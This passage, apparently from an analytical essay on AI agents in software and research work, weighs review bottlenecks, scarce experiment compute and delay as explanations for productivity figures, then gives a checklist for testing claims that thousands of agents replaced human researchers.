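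He and his colleagues looked for signs that developers were inflating their numbers and found few. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and developers produced 2.1 times as many new features and 2.6 times as many bug fixes. These results make it unlikely that developers simply split their work into smaller pieces, but they don't show what the additional features were worth.

*Human review* fell behind at the same company. Pull requests rose 3.1-fold while reviewers rose 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The growth in pull requests is a likely reason for that rise. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggests, based on correlations and interviews, that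 a larger volume of pull requests may push teams to adopt AI review.

The company kept merging code by checking it less, and the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise. Review therefore did little to limit the number of pull requests it merged. Review may limit output more at Anthropic, which says that human code review has become its constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A laboratory that reviews less will merge more code, but it should expect to find some of the mistakes later.

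*Scarce experiment compute* fits OpenAI's figures better. In August, new security rules restricted work on Astra, and the number of GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell 59.2% in a week. Work on other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the decline. Researchers evidently had other uses ready for the chips, although we don't know how valuable those runs were. A shortage of training chips can't explain the results from ordinary software companies, because most of their work needs no training runs.

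The remaining explanation is *delay*. OpenAI's median spending was still around $150 a day in early July, so most of the growth came too late to affect a model released in early September. At the software company, the estimated effect of adopting AI grew from 1.51-fold after three months to 1.99-fold after nine. If delay mainly explains the gap, results should keep improving for some time after token use stops growing.

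The illustrative laboratory can tell these explanations apart by keeping the number of copies constant for a few months. A growing pile of unread results suggests that review is the limit, and a long queue for chips suggests that experiment compute is. If reviewers keep up but reject most of what they read, the work has little value. None of the four explains the rejected NeurIPS papers very well, because those agents had time, money and feedback but lacked the judgement to use them.

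### Checking a claim that "N agents" replaced researchers

Suppose a company announces that 10,000 agents did the work of 5,000 researchers. Before accepting the figure, a reader should check the following:

1. *What N counts.* It could be the average number of agents running, the peak, or everything the company started during the project. Agents that were waiting for an experiment may or may not be in the total.
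2. *How the company converted agents into researchers.* Running time, tokens and completed tasks give very different answers. A conversion from running time assumes that an agent's hour is worth a person's.
3. *Who accepted the results.* A formal proof can pass a program's check. For most research, the judge should be a specialist who had no part in the project and can see the data and code.
4. *How many attempts failed.* One success from a single attempt is much more impressive than the best of 150. The cost should include the failures.
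5. *What people contributed.* Somebody may have chosen the question, redirected the agents, or spent weeks checking the answer. Their hours belong in the comparison.
6. *Whether the human comparison was fair.* The researchers should have had the same tools, experiment compute and opportunity to revise their work.
7. *What else changed.* A newer base model, additional chips or private data could account for much of the gain.
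8. *What fewer agents achieved.* If 1,000 agents reach the same result by the same deadline, the other 9,000 added nothing to it.
9. *What happened afterwards.* Other researchers should be using the findings some months later, or the next model should have improved faster than the growth in training compute would predict.

If the company can answer only the first two questions, it has measured only how much its agents ran. To answer the eighth, it could repeat a smaller project with a tenth of the agents. Without a comparison like this, the claim that the agents did "the work of 5,000 researchers" is a guess about what those researchers would have done.
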